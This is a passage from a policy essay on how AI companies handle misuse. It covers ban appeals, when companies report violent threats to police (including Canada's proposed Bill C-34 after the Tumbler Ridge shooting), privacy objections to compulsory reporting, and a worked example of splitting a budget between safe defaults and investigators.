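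Companies reply that if they explain a rejection in detail, a fraudster will know what to forge next time. That may justify keeping the detection method secret, but a company could still name the rule it thinks someone broke and let a different person review the decision. More than a tenth of the appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 succeeded, so appeals do correct mistakes. In the Google case, the developer got his account back within a day, but he also had a viral post and a reply from a Google DeepMind employee, while most people have only the appeal form.

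### When should a company call the police?

AI companies have mostly written their own rules on when to notify the police. OpenAI does so when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. O'Leary's letter after the Tumbler Ridge shooting implies that the company had loosened its criteria some months earlier. If so, it apparently didn't recheck the accounts it had already banned for violence, although O'Leary said the attacker's account would have met the new criteria. A company that changes its criteria could recheck its most serious past cases in the same week.

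Under its policy on government requests, Anthropic gives user data to the authorities only with valid legal process, such as a warrant, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. The company can apparently also volunteer consumers' conversations to the police. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* reports that a new policy allows this without a court order if the company believes in good faith that it is necessary. The policy reportedly doesn't cover business accounts.

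Canada has proposed the most detailed rules since the shooting. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and then direct the user to a crisis service where a person was available. The same rule would apply to suicide and self-harm.

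The bill would not require companies to notify the police, but each company would have to disclose its criteria for doing so, if it has any, along with the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The regulator would receive all of this, but the public version would leave out the circumstances. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, supports requiring disclosure rather than notification, and notes that a later review would consider whether to make notification compulsory.

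A duty to interrupt might help someone who is angry or in distress and hasn't settled on a plan, but a determined attacker can avoid stating the intention. News From The States reports that the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University allegedly asked ChatGPT shortly before the attack when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Florida's attorney general thinks those questions should have led to a police alert. The sequence is alarming, but none of the questions expresses an intention, so the Canadian rule might not have applied.

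A California Assembly analysis describes a similar proposal, the PAUSE Act, for companion chatbots (those designed to act as a friend or partner). The act would require operators to have a system for responding to statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others.

None of the Canadian rules will apply soon. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), it could take years for the whole bill to come into force, because much of it depends on regulations that nobody has written yet. In September, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported that British Columbia wanted the federal government to change the criminal law to make AI accountable. Later that month, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear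 whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

### The case against compulsory reporting

The false-alarm calculation explains why many lawyers oppose a general duty to report threats. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable". A company that can be penalized for missing a threat, but not for reporting a harmless person, will report almost everything.

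*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, adds that AI companies lack context. Police in Tumbler Ridge, it points out, knew about the attacker's mental health crises and about guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the conversations. This is a good argument against expecting a company to judge the danger alone. It also supports a referral in that case, because the police had the context but not the conversations.

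Privacy is the other main objection. Canada considered monitoring and police reporting for online platforms in 2021, and Geist (2026) recalls that critics feared both over-reporting and wider surveillance of lawful speech. Many people also tell chatbots things they would tell no one else. Someone with violent thoughts who expects the company to pass them on may stop mentioning them, and then nobody can direct that person to help.

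Removing the reporting duty may not remove this pressure. According to an *Epoch Times* article about the bill, unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will lead companies to monitor more conversations and report more of them to the police anyway. That is plausible, because a company needs some system for detecting violent intentions before it can interrupt users who express them.

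Supporters of regulation reply that companies already monitor conversations and decide whom to report. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's posts. Hayes objects in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that American companies make such decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them. On this view, a law would make someone answerable for how companies use surveillance that already exists.

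A narrow duty to notify police seems easier to defend than a broad one. It could cover only cases in which a trained reviewer sees a credible risk of death or serious injury, and protect companies that honestly misjudge whether someone is a threat, whether or not they report them. Regulators would also need to know what happened after each referral. Bill C-34 provides for counting notifications but wouldn't require companies to find out how many of them police judged to be real threats. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the threshold for notifying police is too high or too low.

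### How to divide the effort

Casual misuse is probably far more common than planned misuse, but a single determined actor may do much more harm. Each dollar is best spent where it will prevent the most harm, so dividing a budget in proportion to each group's size, or to the total harm each group does, can waste money.

Suppose 95,000 casual misusers each do 1 unit of harm a year, and 5,000 determined actors each do 50. Determined actors then cause 250,000 of the 345,000 units, or 72%. The company can spend on safe defaults, which affect only casual misusers, or on investigators, who pursue only determined actors. The first million dollars spent on defaults prevents 60% of casual misuse, and the second prevents 10% of what is left. Each million spent on investigators prevents 10% of the remaining misuse by determined actors.

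| Spending | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| First million on safe defaults | 57,000 |
| Second million on safe defaults | 3,800 |
| First million on investigators | 25,000 |
| Second million on investigators | 22,500 |

A company with one million dollars should spend it on defaults, even though casual misusers do less than a third of the harm. With three million, it should spend the other two million on investigators. Real companies don't know these numbers, but the pattern is likely to be common. A developer can build a default once and apply it to every user, while investigators have to examine one group at a time. Defaults also save investigators' time, since they don't have to work out why a user asked for a picture that the tool can't make.

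This reasoning is least reliable for rare disasters. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does 100 million units of harm, the expected harm is 100,000 units a year, slightly more than all the casual misuse in the example. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is only 1,000 units. Nobody can estimate such a probability from past cases, so a company that restricts a model like Mythos relies largely on a judgement of how bad the worst case could be.

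Investigations are also expensive for small companies, which can reduce the cost by sharing what they find. Anthropic reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it co-founded, announced plans in 2026 to share information beyond its members. That could help a small developer recognise a scam network that a larger one has already banned. It would do nothing about nudify sites, because their owners want to keep their customers.
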